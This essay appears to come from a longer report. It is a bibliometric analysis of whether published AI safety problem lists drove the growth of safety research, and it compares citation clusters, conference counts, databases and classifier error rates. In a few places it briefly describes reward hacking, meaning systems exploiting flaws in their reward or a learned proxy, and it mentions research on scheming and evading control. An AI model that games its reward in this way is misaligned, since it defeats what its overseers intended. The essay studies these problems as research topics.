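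A shortage of papers could reflect the difficulty of the problem as much as a lack of interest. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave unintended consequences their lowest rating for tractability, meaning that even a large research effort might not yet achieve much. For example, Amodei and colleagues considered in 2016 penalising a robot according to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present and initial states of its surroundings, but such a robot would try to prevent every change, including those that people make. The penalty could instead be based on the difference between the present state and the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. However, doing nothing can also cause an accident, for instance if a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

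Searching for "side effects" would return many papers about medicines and could miss AI papers that describe the problem in terms of low-impact agents or reversible actions. Counting the relevant papers would require searching the conference proceedings for all of these terms and reading the results.

Reward hacking may have drawn more work, but neither conference count isolates it. Hendrycks and colleagues called it proxy gaming and connected it with adversarial robustness. If a neural network learns to predict what people want, it will make some errors, and a second system trained to maximise the network's score can do better by finding them, much as an attacker looks for inputs that fool a classifier. A paper about this could reasonably fall under alignment training, adversarial robustness or scalable oversight. All 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count are available in searchable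 form, so a researcher could at least find the ones that mention reward hacking and check who wrote them.

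## Did the lists cause the growth?

The most cited papers in the largest areas of safety research came out before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so it did not found those areas. It may still have led researchers to work on particular problems, or to start a few years earlier than they otherwise would have, but nobody seems to have tested whether it did. The growth also has several other possible causes, some of which fit the timing of the growth better than the paper does.

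### Where the large research areas came from

The best evidence about origins comes from Toner and Acharya, because citation clusters show which earlier papers a body of research builds on. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out what its goal should be, usually from people, instead of following one that a programmer wrote down.

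They took these areas from a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind and from the sample topics for an Open Philanthropy fellowship. They drew their search terms from the same two documents and a literature review, including "safe exploration" and "scalable supervision", both phrases from the 2016 list. They also searched with Chinese translations of the terms but found no further clusters.

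The table shows the eight clusters left after the researchers screened them by hand. They estimated the last column by reading a random sample from each cluster, with a margin of ±10 percentage points.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data | 967 | 82% |
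| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to train robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

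Two of the reward-learning clusters have two figures because the study's main text and appendix differ. By these estimates, between 12,400 and 12,700 of the 15,197 papers were relevant. Even the full 15,197 were less than 1 percent of the 1.9 million papers in the clusters that were mostly AI research.

The most cited robustness papers are by Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015). They introduced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. Szegedy and colleagues changed a photograph of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and their classifier labeled it an ostrich with high confidence. In interpretability, a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus on seeing inside image-recognition networks has more than twice as many citations as the next most cited paper.

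The leading works on reward learning are older still: a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches behaviour and infers the goal behind it. Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2000 paper 15 years before he helped write the 2015 list of research priorities.

None of these six works is a problem list, and all predate "Concrete Problems". Toner and Acharya found "Concrete Problems" in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers, which they called a grab bag. The cluster contains philosophical work on AI risk, discussions of superintelligence and some technical safety research, and they judged only 41 percent of it relevant. Its most cited work is Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. "Concrete Problems" is second, ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

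This grouping is awkward because the paper was meant to get away from speculation about superintelligent machines. If robustness or reward learning had grown out of the list, papers on those topics should have cited it heavily, and the algorithm would probably have grouped it with one of those areas.

### What the clusters can't show

Each paper apparently belongs to only one cluster, which puts a list of several problems at a disadvantage. Suppose 2,000 papers cite a list, 300 from each of four technical clusters and 800 from a cluster of general discussion. An algorithm that assigned each paper to the cluster with the most links to it would put the list in the general cluster, although 60 percent of its citations came from technical work.

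The rankings of most cited works also cover only papers inside each cluster, so "Concrete Problems" couldn't have appeared among the leading works on robustness, however many robustness papers cited it. It would not have come first even if it had been included, because the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues already had more than 6,000 citations when the study came out in early 2022, more than "Concrete Problems" seems to have today.

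A list can also change the direction of an existing field. Someone who had studied inverse reinforcement learning since 2010 might have read the list and started working on how to supervise systems that people can't fully check. Their new papers would still cite the classics of 2000 and 2004 and stay in the same cluster. Toner and Acharya knew of some reward learning researchers who were motivated by the difficulty of specifying goals, but they thought much of the work in those clusters had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

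The study also covers several of the five problems poorly. It had no search terms for side effects or distributional shift. None of the eight clusters centres on safe exploration, although that was a search term. The study may have missed papers on safe exploration that were grouped into clusters about reinforcement learning in general.

### Growth before and after June 2016

The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Their output rose slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from about 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. Reward learning had more papers in the early 2010s and grew less steeply, perhaps because interest in robotics had been steadier than interest in deep learning.

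The take-off in 2017 came about when one would expect the first papers from people who had read the list in the summer of 2016, but also when one would expect a wave of follow-ups to the adversarial examples papers of 2014 and 2015. The timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the slow rise that began in 2015 can't be an effect of a list published in June 2016.

Differences in growth between the areas suggest that being on the 2016 list was not the main cause. Robustness and interpretability grew fastest, although adversarial attacks and interpretability were not among the list's five problems. Reward learning, which is closely connected with one of the five, scalable oversight, grew the least.

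This comparison is crude because it uses only three broad areas, and reward learning also includes a lot of ordinary robotics. The cluster that contains the list itself grew steadily from 2010, and Toner and Acharya describe no jump after 2016.

### The case for influence

Supporters of the lists still have a good case, because the lists gave problems shared names. Before 2016, a student worried about robots that exploit flaws in their reward function had to explain the idea from scratch. Afterwards, the student could write "reward hacking", cite a paper with authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and expect a supervisor or reviewer to recognise the subject. Shared names also help people working on the same problem in different departments find one another's papers.

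The list also gave beginners somewhere to start, because Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each problem. On the day it came out, OpenAI reported that it was already adding some of the problems to OpenAI Gym, its collection of simulated environments for testing reinforcement learning. A shared test lets researchers compare a new method with earlier ones without first building a simulator. OpenAI employed one of the list's authors, so its additions to Gym don't count as uptake by others, but they could have made the problems easier for others to take up.

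The field grew after the lists were published, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review found. Later researchers also organised the field by the lists' categories. These categories appear in the search terms of the 2020 keyword study, in both recent conference counts and in Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety.

These categories show that the lists influenced how people describe the field. They are weaker evidence about why researchers chose their topics, because someone can classify a paper under a category that its writers had never heard of. Some of the names, such as safe exploration, were in use before 2016, so their appearance in later papers did not necessarily come from the list.

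A list could also have influenced researchers through funders. After Open Philanthropy endorsed "Concrete Problems", a student could have received money for work on a listed problem without reading the list. But most of the paper's authors were already advising the funder. Open Philanthropy may have liked the list because it reflected views the funder and these advisors had formed together. If so, it would probably have funded similar work anyway.

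It is hard to find researchers who have publicly credited a list for their choice of topic. The blogger who discovered the 2016 paper through a video had not yet done research in the field. This lack of testimony is only weak evidence against the lists' influence, because machine-learning papers seldom explain why their authors chose a topic. A survey could ask them, but some would probably remember the famous paper and forget the conversation with a colleague that actually persuaded them.

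### Results that gave researchers a method

A new technical result can attract people to a problem more effectively than a description of the problem. Jacob Steinhardt gave an example during the dispute over the public safety database. He thought neural network verification had become popular with academics because two early papers, one by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter and the other by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, had offered promising approaches that many other people were now trying to extend.

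Wong and Kolter's method shows why this is plausible. If an attacker can slightly alter every pixel of a photograph, there are too many possible alterations to test one by one, and the outputs they produce form a complicated shape. Wong and Kolter calculated a simpler, flat-sided shape that is certain to contain all of those outputs. If every point in that shape gives the correct label, no attack of that size can succeed.

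Sometimes the simpler shape is so big that it includes points that give a wrong label, although no real alteration would produce them. The method then can't show whether the network is safe. This leaves clear work for other people, who can look for a tighter shape, a faster calculation or a version that handles larger networks. They can measure whether they have succeeded, and a conference reviewer can see it too.

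Verification was one of the four technical headings in the problem list that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published in 2015, about three years before the two papers. If Steinhardt is right, listing the problem was not enough to make it popular, and researchers took it up once there was a method they could improve.

Steinhardt helped write both the 2016 list and the paper with Raghunathan, so he had an interest in both explanations. He could have credited the list and didn't, which makes his account more believable. But the two explanations are not fully separate, because the concerns that led him to co-write the list may also have led him to verification. In that case, the people who wrote the list influenced the field through their own research. He made the argument in an online comment and did not count papers before and after either event.

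The same account fits adversarial examples. The papers of 2014 and 2015 gave researchers a striking failure and a way to reproduce it, and the large robustness cluster grew around them. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the topic's prestige had led people to neglect related problems. Side effects may be the opposite case, since the problem has a clear name but no method that obviously works.

### Language models, laws and money

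The sharpest rise in safety's share of conference papers came between 2023 and 2024, about eight years after "Concrete Problems" and three years after the 2021 list. Researchers usually take a year or two to turn an idea into a conference paper, so the timing fits the spread of chatbots after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 much better than it fits either list.

Language models also gave safety researchers real systems to study. The office robot that cheats its reward was imaginary in 2016, but by 2023 a doctoral student could write a paper about getting a chatbot to break its own rules. The growth was concentrated in this kind of work, since research on attacking, constraining or evaluating models dominated the ten-conference count by 2025.

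These models may have made the lists matter more. People who were suddenly worried about chatbots needed problems to work on, and the lists provided some. If so, the 2016 list had a delayed effect that depended on later technology. No study has distinguished this from the simpler possibility that the models would have drawn the same researchers to the same problems without any list.

Laws may also explain some of the growth, at least in interpretability research. The European Union came a close second to the United States in that area, while China lagged far behind, although Chinese work on robustness was growing fast. Toner and Acharya suggest that one reason may be Europe's 2016 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It includes provisions on people's right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed their data, and lawyers have disputed whether these apply to machine-learning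 models. A problem list available to everyone in the same month would not easily explain these regional differences.

Grants and jobs from safety organisations seem a less likely explanation for the recent growth. In the three-conference count, only about 5 percent of safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, and most of the papers from 2026 had no visible tie to any safety organisation. These organisations can't have paid directly for most of the recent work, though they could have in the first years, when more of the papers had ties to them.

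Research on other sciences also suggests that funding only weakly induces scientists to change direction (Myers 2020, cited in Jin, Ma and Uzzi 2021, *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*). The prospect of a job may have a stronger effect. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI or Anthropic has a good reason to write a safety paper, but if the student writes it before applying, the paper will show no tie to either company.

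### A test that compares listed and unlisted topics

Testing whether a list made a difference would mean comparing the problems on it with similar unlisted problems, before and after publication. No such study of an AI safety list appears to exist, but Jin and colleagues did a similar study of scientific prizes. They asked whether a topic grows faster after someone known for working on it wins a prize.

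They started with 405 prizes, awarded between 1970 and 2007, and linked them to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had won no prize. The matched topics had to have grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the award, by six measures that included papers, citations and the number of scientists who were new to the topic. They then followed both groups for ten years and calculated the gap between them:

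Δₜ = ln *Y*ₜ − ln *M*ₜ

*Y*ₜ is the prizewinning topic's figure in year *t*, and *M*ₜ is the average for its matched topics. If a topic has 60 papers in a given year and its matches average 40, Δₜ is about 0.41. Raising *e* to that power and subtracting 1 gives the percentage gap, which is 50 percent.

Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics had about 40 percent more papers and 37 percent more new entrants than their matched topics. The gap opened in the first year after the prize and kept widening. Funding didn't explain the gap in the data on US National Institutes of Health grants, where funding for the prizewinning topics stayed flat before and after the award.

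Jin and colleagues nevertheless call the relationship non-causal. Prize committees don't choose topics at random, and they might pick those that insiders expect to grow. Matching topics on past growth accounts for those that were already growing faster, but it can't account for experts' hunches about which topics will grow next.

A test of the 2016 list, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", would compare the listed problems with similar unlisted ones. It would have to assume that, without the list, both groups would have kept growing at similar rates. That assumption could fail in either direction. Amodei and colleagues may have chosen problems they sensed were about to become popular, which would make the list look more effective than it was. They may also have chosen some that were unusually hard, which would make it look less effective.

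Four further conditions would have to hold, or the researcher would have to adjust for them:

- Nothing else should have hit the listed problems at the same moment. For the 2016 list, the test would measure the joint effect of the list and Open Philanthropy's hint of funding.
- The list should not have changed the matched topics. If it drew ten papers a year away from an unlisted topic to a listed one, the gap would grow by 20 papers while the total stayed the same. If it raised interest in safety generally, the matches would grow too and hide some of the effect.
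- New names should not be mistaken for new work. A roboticist who had always studied cautious learning might start to call it "safe exploration" after 2016, and a keyword search would then report growth. A classifier should judge what each paper does, with the list's own phrases removed from the text.
- The matched topics need comparable histories, which new subjects don't have. Adversarial examples had almost no papers before 2014, so nobody could match them on ten years of earlier growth.

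The small number of problems also makes it hard to tell whether the list had an effect. In the prize study, 60 percent of the topics outgrew their matches, which was convincing because there were thousands of topics. With five problems, 60 percent would be three. If the list had no effect and each problem had an even chance of outgrowing its matches, three or more would do so half the time, and all five would do so about one time in 32.

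Adding the 2021 list's 12 problems would help somewhat, although several repeat earlier ones. The lists' different dates would also help, because if work on each problem sped up soon after a list first named it, the later arrival of chatbots couldn't explain the growth that began in 2016 or 2017. A researcher would need conference data from about 2006 onwards, but the two narrow counts of safety papers begin in 2019 and 2020.

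The test should also report each year separately, because a list may only cause work to appear sooner. Steinhardt accepted that papers like those he was defending would probably have appeared within three years anyway. If the same is true of papers that a list inspires, the gap should open soon after the list is published and then close. Comparing only the first year with the tenth would miss this.

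### Following the people who switched

Paper counts can't show which researchers changed subjects. A second test would take everyone who first published on a listed problem after June 2016, look up what they had worked on before, and do the same for newcomers to the matched topics. If the list recruited people, newcomers to the listed problems should come from distant parts of machine learning more often than newcomers to the matched topics do, and more of them should have switched in the two or three years after the list was published.

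The details of each move could help to tell the explanations apart. Someone who cites the list in their first paper on reward hacking may have chosen the topic because of the list. Someone whose first verification paper extends Wong and Kolter's method, and who never mentions a list, more likely chose it because of the method. A newcomer who joined a safety laboratory the year before may have chosen it because of the job. These are only clues, since a person can read a list, take a job and adopt a method in the same year. The researcher would also need to interview some of these people.

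Many newcomers have no earlier subject to switch from. In the prize study, 46 percent of those who entered a prizewinning topic were publishing for the first time. If safety is similar, a study of switchers would miss nearly half of the newcomers, and they are the doctoral students whom a list of open problems should suit best. Researchers could instead check the supervisors' earlier papers to see whether the student had brought a new subject into the group.

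### Priority lists in other sciences

Researchers in conservation and medicine publish lists of priorities too, and some of them have gone back to see what happened. A group of conservation scientists drew up 100 questions about biodiversity in 2008 and published them the next year. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, found 229 papers that had cited this list by July 2016 and sorted them by their reason for doing so:

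- 104 (45 percent) cited it to support a general statement about the importance of conserving biodiversity.
- 70 (31 percent) cited it to justify research on one of its topics.
- 32 (14 percent) cited it while compiling a list of their own.
- 5 (2 percent) named topics that they thought it should have included.

The 31 percent is higher than the 5 to 19 percent implied by the illustrative calculation for "Concrete Problems", though citation habits may differ greatly between the two fields. Even the 70 papers don't prove that the list attracted researchers to the subject, because a scientist who has already decided to study river fish can search for a list that describes the subject as urgent and cite it in a grant application.

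Jucker and colleagues also asked 222 people to rate the questions' relevance, and used the number of review articles on each question to estimate how much research it had received. Of the 100 questions, 21 had above-average relevance and below-average research. Questions about freshwater ecosystems were prominent among these, so being on the list had not been enough to attract much research on them. Because the study had no comparable questions from outside the list, it can't show whether the list increased research on the better-studied ones.

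Health researchers have looked more closely at what happens after a list is published. The James Lind Alliance, a British programme, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to agree on the ten most important research questions about a condition. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who had led these partnerships, taken part in them or worked with their lists. Many of the leaders doubted that publicising a list was enough, because someone still had to turn broad topics into questions that a study could answer and find a suitable funder for each.

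A published list doesn't always lead to research. Seven years after the list for Lyme disease, no research in the UK had addressed its priorities. Its organisers had been unable to recruit any clinical researchers to their steering group, because the nature of the chronic illness is in dispute. Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many of the alliance's topics had received funding, although more than 100 partnerships had already used its method.

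By these standards, "Concrete Problems" had some advantages. Its authors were active in the field they wanted to influence, they suggested experiments, and a funder was interested from the start. A list of priorities for children's emergency medicine had similar advantages. A network of researchers in the UK and Ireland compiled it in 2015 from questions its members had sent in. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies at several hospitals have since addressed most of them. But the list was the basis for the network's own research agenda, so its success doesn't show that a list can attract outsiders.

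## How much do the answers depend on definitions and databases?

Published figures for safety's share of AI research range from 0.8 percent to more than 8 percent. The studies define safety differently, but they also cover different years and kinds of publication, and those choices can affect the figure more than the definition does.

### A broad definition that gives a low share

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also published Toner and Acharya's study of citation clusters. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles on AI safety released between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312 percent over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

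ETO counts research on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs in real-world conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This covers robustness, explainability, bias and the testing of deployed systems as well as alignment. It leaves out most privacy research. It also leaves out research agendas, so ETO probably wouldn't count "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself.

This broad definition gives a higher share than the narrow one over similar years. From 2020 to 2023, only 320 of the 34,617 papers accepted by the ten conferences, or 0.9 percent, met the narrow definition. The narrow count's 6.4 percent in 2025 is higher than ETO's share largely because ETO's figures stop in 2023, just before the steepest rise.

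ETO also divides by a much larger total. If 45,000 articles are 2 percent of AI research, the total is about 2.25 million, more than 30 times the number of papers the ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. ETO includes AI research from every discipline, and someone who uses a neural network to forecast crop yields has little reason to write about safety.

The share also varies by country. Using an earlier edition of the data, Semafor reported that safety accounted for 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1 percent of Chinese papers. The worldwide share could therefore stay flat even if each country's share rose, provided that Chinese research grew faster than American research. Semafor noted that CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funds much safety research.

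The citation averages are a poor guide to a typical article, because a few articles receive most of the citations. In the latest data from ETO's Research Almanac, which cover 2019 to 2024, American researchers contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which averaged 48 citations each. The 1,643 of these that ranked among the most cited tenth of safety articles averaged 235. About one-seventh of the American articles therefore received about two-thirds of the citations.

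Those 11,829 articles made up 21 percent of the worldwide total, which was therefore about 56,000. The American share had been 40 percent in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, and 30 percent in the next edition. The fall from 30 to 21 percent can't be due only to a change in who does the research. Thirty percent of 45,000 is 13,500 articles, so the American count fell by about 1,700 when 2024 replaced 2018 in the six-year window. But American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so the replacement should have raised the count.

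A change in the underlying records is more likely. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes a collection drawn from six databases, including Web of Science. ETO's *Documentation* now lists five sources, and Web of Science is not among them. Losing one source could change which articles have a known author address, and any study that uses addresses to identify outsiders faces the same risk.

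### The estimates side by side

The table below includes every estimate that allows a share to be calculated. A share can't be calculated for collections without a total for comparison. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed a curated set of 3,550 papers on safety and ethics, but the size of a curated set doesn't show how common such papers are.

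| Source | What counts | Corpus | Years | Papers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | Citation clusters that are mostly AI research | Before 2022 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| ETO | Broad, with bias and explainability | AI articles in English, including preprints | 2018–23 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Semafor, from ETO data | Same as ETO | AI papers by Chinese authors | 2017–21 | — | 1% |
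| Semafor, from ETO data | Same as ETO | AI papers by American authors | 2017–21 | about 8,600 | 5% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Broad, safety keywords only | Twelve conferences and some workshops | 2020–25 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow | Ten conferences | 2020–25 | 2,182 | 3.1% (from 0.5% to 6.4%) |
| Three-conference count | Narrow | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | 2019–26 | 2,328 | 4.2% (from 0.3% to 8.3%) |
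| Stanford HAI, security and safety | Keywords, with computer security | Six conferences | 2023–25 | 1,438 | 3.2% to 4.4% |
| Stanford HAI, responsible AI | Keywords, with privacy and fairness | Six conferences | 2020–25 | 5,620 | 9.0% to 11.6% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Safety and reliability | Generative-AI papers from companies and universities | 2020–25 | about 690 | 16% |

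The three-conference count varies from 0.3 to 8.3 percent across years, using the same definition and the same conferences. Differences in year alone can therefore account for almost the whole range of published figures, so a share is hard to interpret without its year.

Changing the definition has a smaller effect when the set of papers stays the same. In the ten-conference corpus, the lenient first screen gives 4.6 percent over the whole period and the stricter second stage gives 3.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller's 2.8 percent would rise to 3.4 percent if it included the 609 papers that matched both safety and ethics keywords. But definitions that give similar totals can still select very different papers.

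### Scopus against Google Scholar

Databases affect citation counts even more than they affect shares. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus, a commercial database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, in June 2025 for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They analysed 608 publications with 3,971 citations in total. One passage gives the total as 6,071, but that must be a slip, because only 3,971 fits their average of 6.53 per publication.

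"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone has roughly as many citations on Google Scholar as the Scopus total, according to two informal, unconfirmed readings. The reading closest in time to the Scopus search, 3,661 in about August 2025, is 8 percent below that total. The other, a rough figure of 5,000, is well above it but dates from ten months after the search.

Three things explain how one paper can match a whole field:

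- The paper is missing from the Scopus corpus. Its title contains "AI Safety", so the search would have found any record of it, and even a fraction of its Google Scholar citations would have put it first. The most cited publication in the corpus has 104. Amodei and colleagues released their list as a preprint, and Azmi and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed work, although they cite the list in their own literature review.
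- The search finds a phrase, and many influential papers don't use it. The heavily cited 2015 paper on adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues isn't in the corpus either.
- The databases count different citing documents. Scopus counts citations from publications it indexes, while Google Scholar also picks up citations in preprints, theses and reports.

The phrase search also returns irrelevant work. Its 20 most cited publications include a review of methods for monitoring batteries in electric aircraft.

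The search also misses much of the recent conference literature. Azmi and colleagues found 198 publications from 2024 across all the journals and conferences in Scopus, while the ten-conference count includes 580 safety papers from that year. The average of 6.5 citations, compared with ETO's 28, doesn't show that safety research has little influence, because the two averages are based on largely different sets of papers and different ways of counting citations.

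### Preprints, workshops and forum posts

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because preprints haven't passed peer review, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and there is no practical way to search for all the relevant ones. These are good reasons in a study of who works with whom at conferences, but in a study of recruitment, each kind of missing publication distorts the answer differently.

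Forum posts come largely from people already in the safety community. Counting only conference papers therefore misses more work by insiders than by outsiders, and outsiders' share of those papers is probably higher than their share of all safety research.

Workshop papers may have the opposite effect. Workshops accept shorter and less finished work, which suits a student trying a new problem. If the student's paper on reward hacking appears at a workshop and never becomes a full conference paper, main-track counts omit a clear example of uptake. Roytburg and Miller included workshops that publish proceedings, but both narrow conference counts excluded all workshops.

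The missing publications also affect which problems seem neglected. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3 percent of the confirmed safety papers, on four subjects connected with catastrophic risk: controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. They concluded that the field's peer-reviewed research barely addresses the dangers the field warns the public about. This holds for the main tracks of ten conferences, but they left out preprints and industry reports, where researchers may publish much more of this work.

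Adding every preprint would require someone to decide which of the 1,777 preprints on RLHF from 2025 were safety research. Those preprints alone outnumber the 1,282 safety papers of all kinds that the ten conferences accepted that year.

### How small errors can halve the growth

Suppose conferences accept 10,000 papers in an early year and 10,000 in a later one, and the share of safety papers rises twelvefold, from 0.5 percent to 6 percent. A classifier finds 90 percent of the safety papers and mislabels 0.5 percent of the others as safety papers.

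| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual safety papers | 50 | 600 |
| Safety papers found | 45 | 540 |
| Other papers wrongly admitted | 50 | 47 |
| Total counted as safety | 95 | 587 |
| Measured share | 0.95% | 5.87% |

The measured share rises only about sixfold. In the early year, more than half of the papers counted as safety are mistakes, although the classifier is right about more than 99 percent of all papers. In the later year, the mistakes hardly matter. The general formula is

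*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

where *m* is the measured share, *p* the true share, *s* the fraction of safety papers found, and *f* the fraction of other papers wrongly admitted. If *s* and *f* stay constant, the measured rise in percentage points is the true rise multiplied by (*s* − *f*). Here that turns 5.5 points into 4.9, which is a much smaller distortion than turning twelvefold growth into sixfold growth.

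Errors can exaggerate growth too, if the classifier works better on later papers. A language model may recognise safety research more easily in abstracts about chatbots than in older ones about simulated robots. If it found half of the early safety papers and 90 percent of the later ones, with no false positives, a twelvefold rise from 0.5 to 6 percent would be measured as an almost 22-fold rise from 0.25 to 5.4 percent.

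The three-conference count is partly protected against the first kind of error. Its classifier labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so it can't have wrongly included more than a third of 1 percent of papers that year. But if it wrongly included even 0.2 percent in both 2019 and 2026, about five of the nine were mistakes, and the real growth was about 60-fold instead of 25-fold.

ETO's classifier has the same problem on a larger scale. ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, their labels matched ETO's 75 percent of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules to produce rough labels for many more articles, and trained the classifier on those labels. In a test, 73 percent of the articles that the classifier labelled as safety were about safety, and it found 80 percent of the safety articles.

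If those rates held across AI research, about 32,900 of the 45,000 articles would be correctly classified, and adding the missed ones would bring the total to about 41,200, so the errors would nearly cancel out. But the first rate depends on how common safety research is among the test articles. ETO chose articles for labelling partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety research was probably far more common there than in AI research as a whole. If the classifier wrongly admits 1 percent of unrelated AI articles, about half of the 45,000 are mistakes, and the true share is closer to 1.3 percent than 2 percent.

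Some of the rules also used publication dates. If they made the classifier more likely to label recent articles as safety, some of the measured growth would be an artifact of the rules. ETO has not published an estimate of the trend without those rules, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Roytburg and Miller's keyword test shows that an error rate measured in a test can be far off for a full corpus. The safety keywords had a false-positive rate of 41 percent in the test, but the safety and ethics keywords together matched only 12 percent of papers in the full proceedings. The test's false positives may include ethics papers, which probably share far more vocabulary with safety research than ordinary machine-learning papers do.

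The study's second filter, a language model, kept 98 percent of the ICLR papers that matched a keyword but only 53 percent of the NeurIPS papers, although the two conferences cover similar subjects. Comparing the study's numbers across conferences is therefore risky.

### Searches that find their own vocabulary

A search is circular when its keywords come from the literature whose influence it is meant to measure. For example, searching for "reward hacking" to count how many people took up a problem from the 2016 list will find those who adopted the list's term, but will miss an economist who studies the same failure as "gaming of performance measures". It may also miss machine-learning researchers who write about "overoptimization". The list will therefore look more central to the subject than it is.

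Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys that treat the five problems listed in 2016 as the field's foundation, then tested the keywords on safety papers drawn at random from the same surveys. Those surveys were unlikely to include papers that described the same problems in the language of control engineering, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the search would miss them.

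Even a search built around a problem list can leave out some of the listed problems. Roytburg and Miller print about 80 of their 114 safety keywords. The printed keywords include "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift", but not "side effects" or "safe exploration". Finding few papers on side effects in their corpus would therefore be weak evidence that researchers had neglected the problem.

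Selecting papers by the terms used in the problem lists can also inflate growth. If a roboticist starts to call familiar work "safe exploration", the count rises even though the research hasn't changed. Searching for older names as well would reduce this error, but only for names the searcher knows.

ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes 18 citation clusters on "trustworthy AI", with 29,858 articles over five years. ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles over the same length of time. The two definitions overlap, with robustness and explainability prominent in both, so adding the totals would count some articles twice. But someone who searched for only one of the two phrases could miss thousands of relevant articles.

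### Relabelling

Authors can also relabel their own work. A group that has built filters for abusive comments since 2018 might describe its 2024 paper as "guardrails for safe AI" because reviewers and funders have become interested in safety. The paper would add to the safety count even though the group had not changed subject. Such relabelling would make the lists look better at attracting researchers than they were.

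No study in the table measured relabelling. The closest evidence comes from the second stage of Silva and Oduro's classification. Of the papers that had passed the safety screen, 31 percent were rejected at this stage because safety was only a side note. The equivalent figure for ethics was 19 percent. Authors might use the language of safety more loosely than the language of ethics, but the gap might also reflect the many ordinary meanings of "safe" in engineering.

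Papers that mention safety only in passing fell from roughly three-quarters or more of the screened papers in 2020 to about a fifth or a quarter in 2025, because the gap between the screened and confirmed shares stayed steady while both grew. If such mentions were driving the growth, these papers should have become a larger part of the screened papers.

This is fairly good evidence against the crudest kind of relabelling, even though the second stage produced the study's least reliable label. It can't rule out more thorough relabelling, because the model read only titles and abstracts. If the group with the comment filters rewrote its whole abstract around AI safety, the model would classify the paper as having a real safety motive.

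The classifier can also label a paper as safety research when its authors don't. In 37 percent of the confirmed safety papers, the abstract describes no harm. Many of these may be interpretability papers whose authors only wanted to understand neural networks, not to follow a trend or answer a problem list.

The Scopus data offer another rough check, and they suggest that relabelling does not explain most of the growth. If it did, use of the phrase "AI safety" should have grown faster than the number of papers a model classifies as safety research from their content. Azmi and colleagues found 38 publications using "AI safety" or "safe AI" in 2020 and 198 in 2024, a fivefold rise, while the content-based count at the ten conferences grew 17-fold over the same years. The two searches cover different publications, so a better test would count both the phrase and the content in the same proceedings.

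The same Scopus series covers the years just after the 2016 list, which the narrow conference counts leave out. It has 2 publications from 2016, 10 from 2017, 19 from 2018 and 31 from 2019. The list may have helped spread the phrase "AI safety", which appears in its title. But the phrase was already in use, and the most prolific author in the corpus, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, had published on "safety engineering" for advanced AI in 2013. The rise could reflect new research, existing research under a new name, or both, and these numbers are too small and coarse to tell which.
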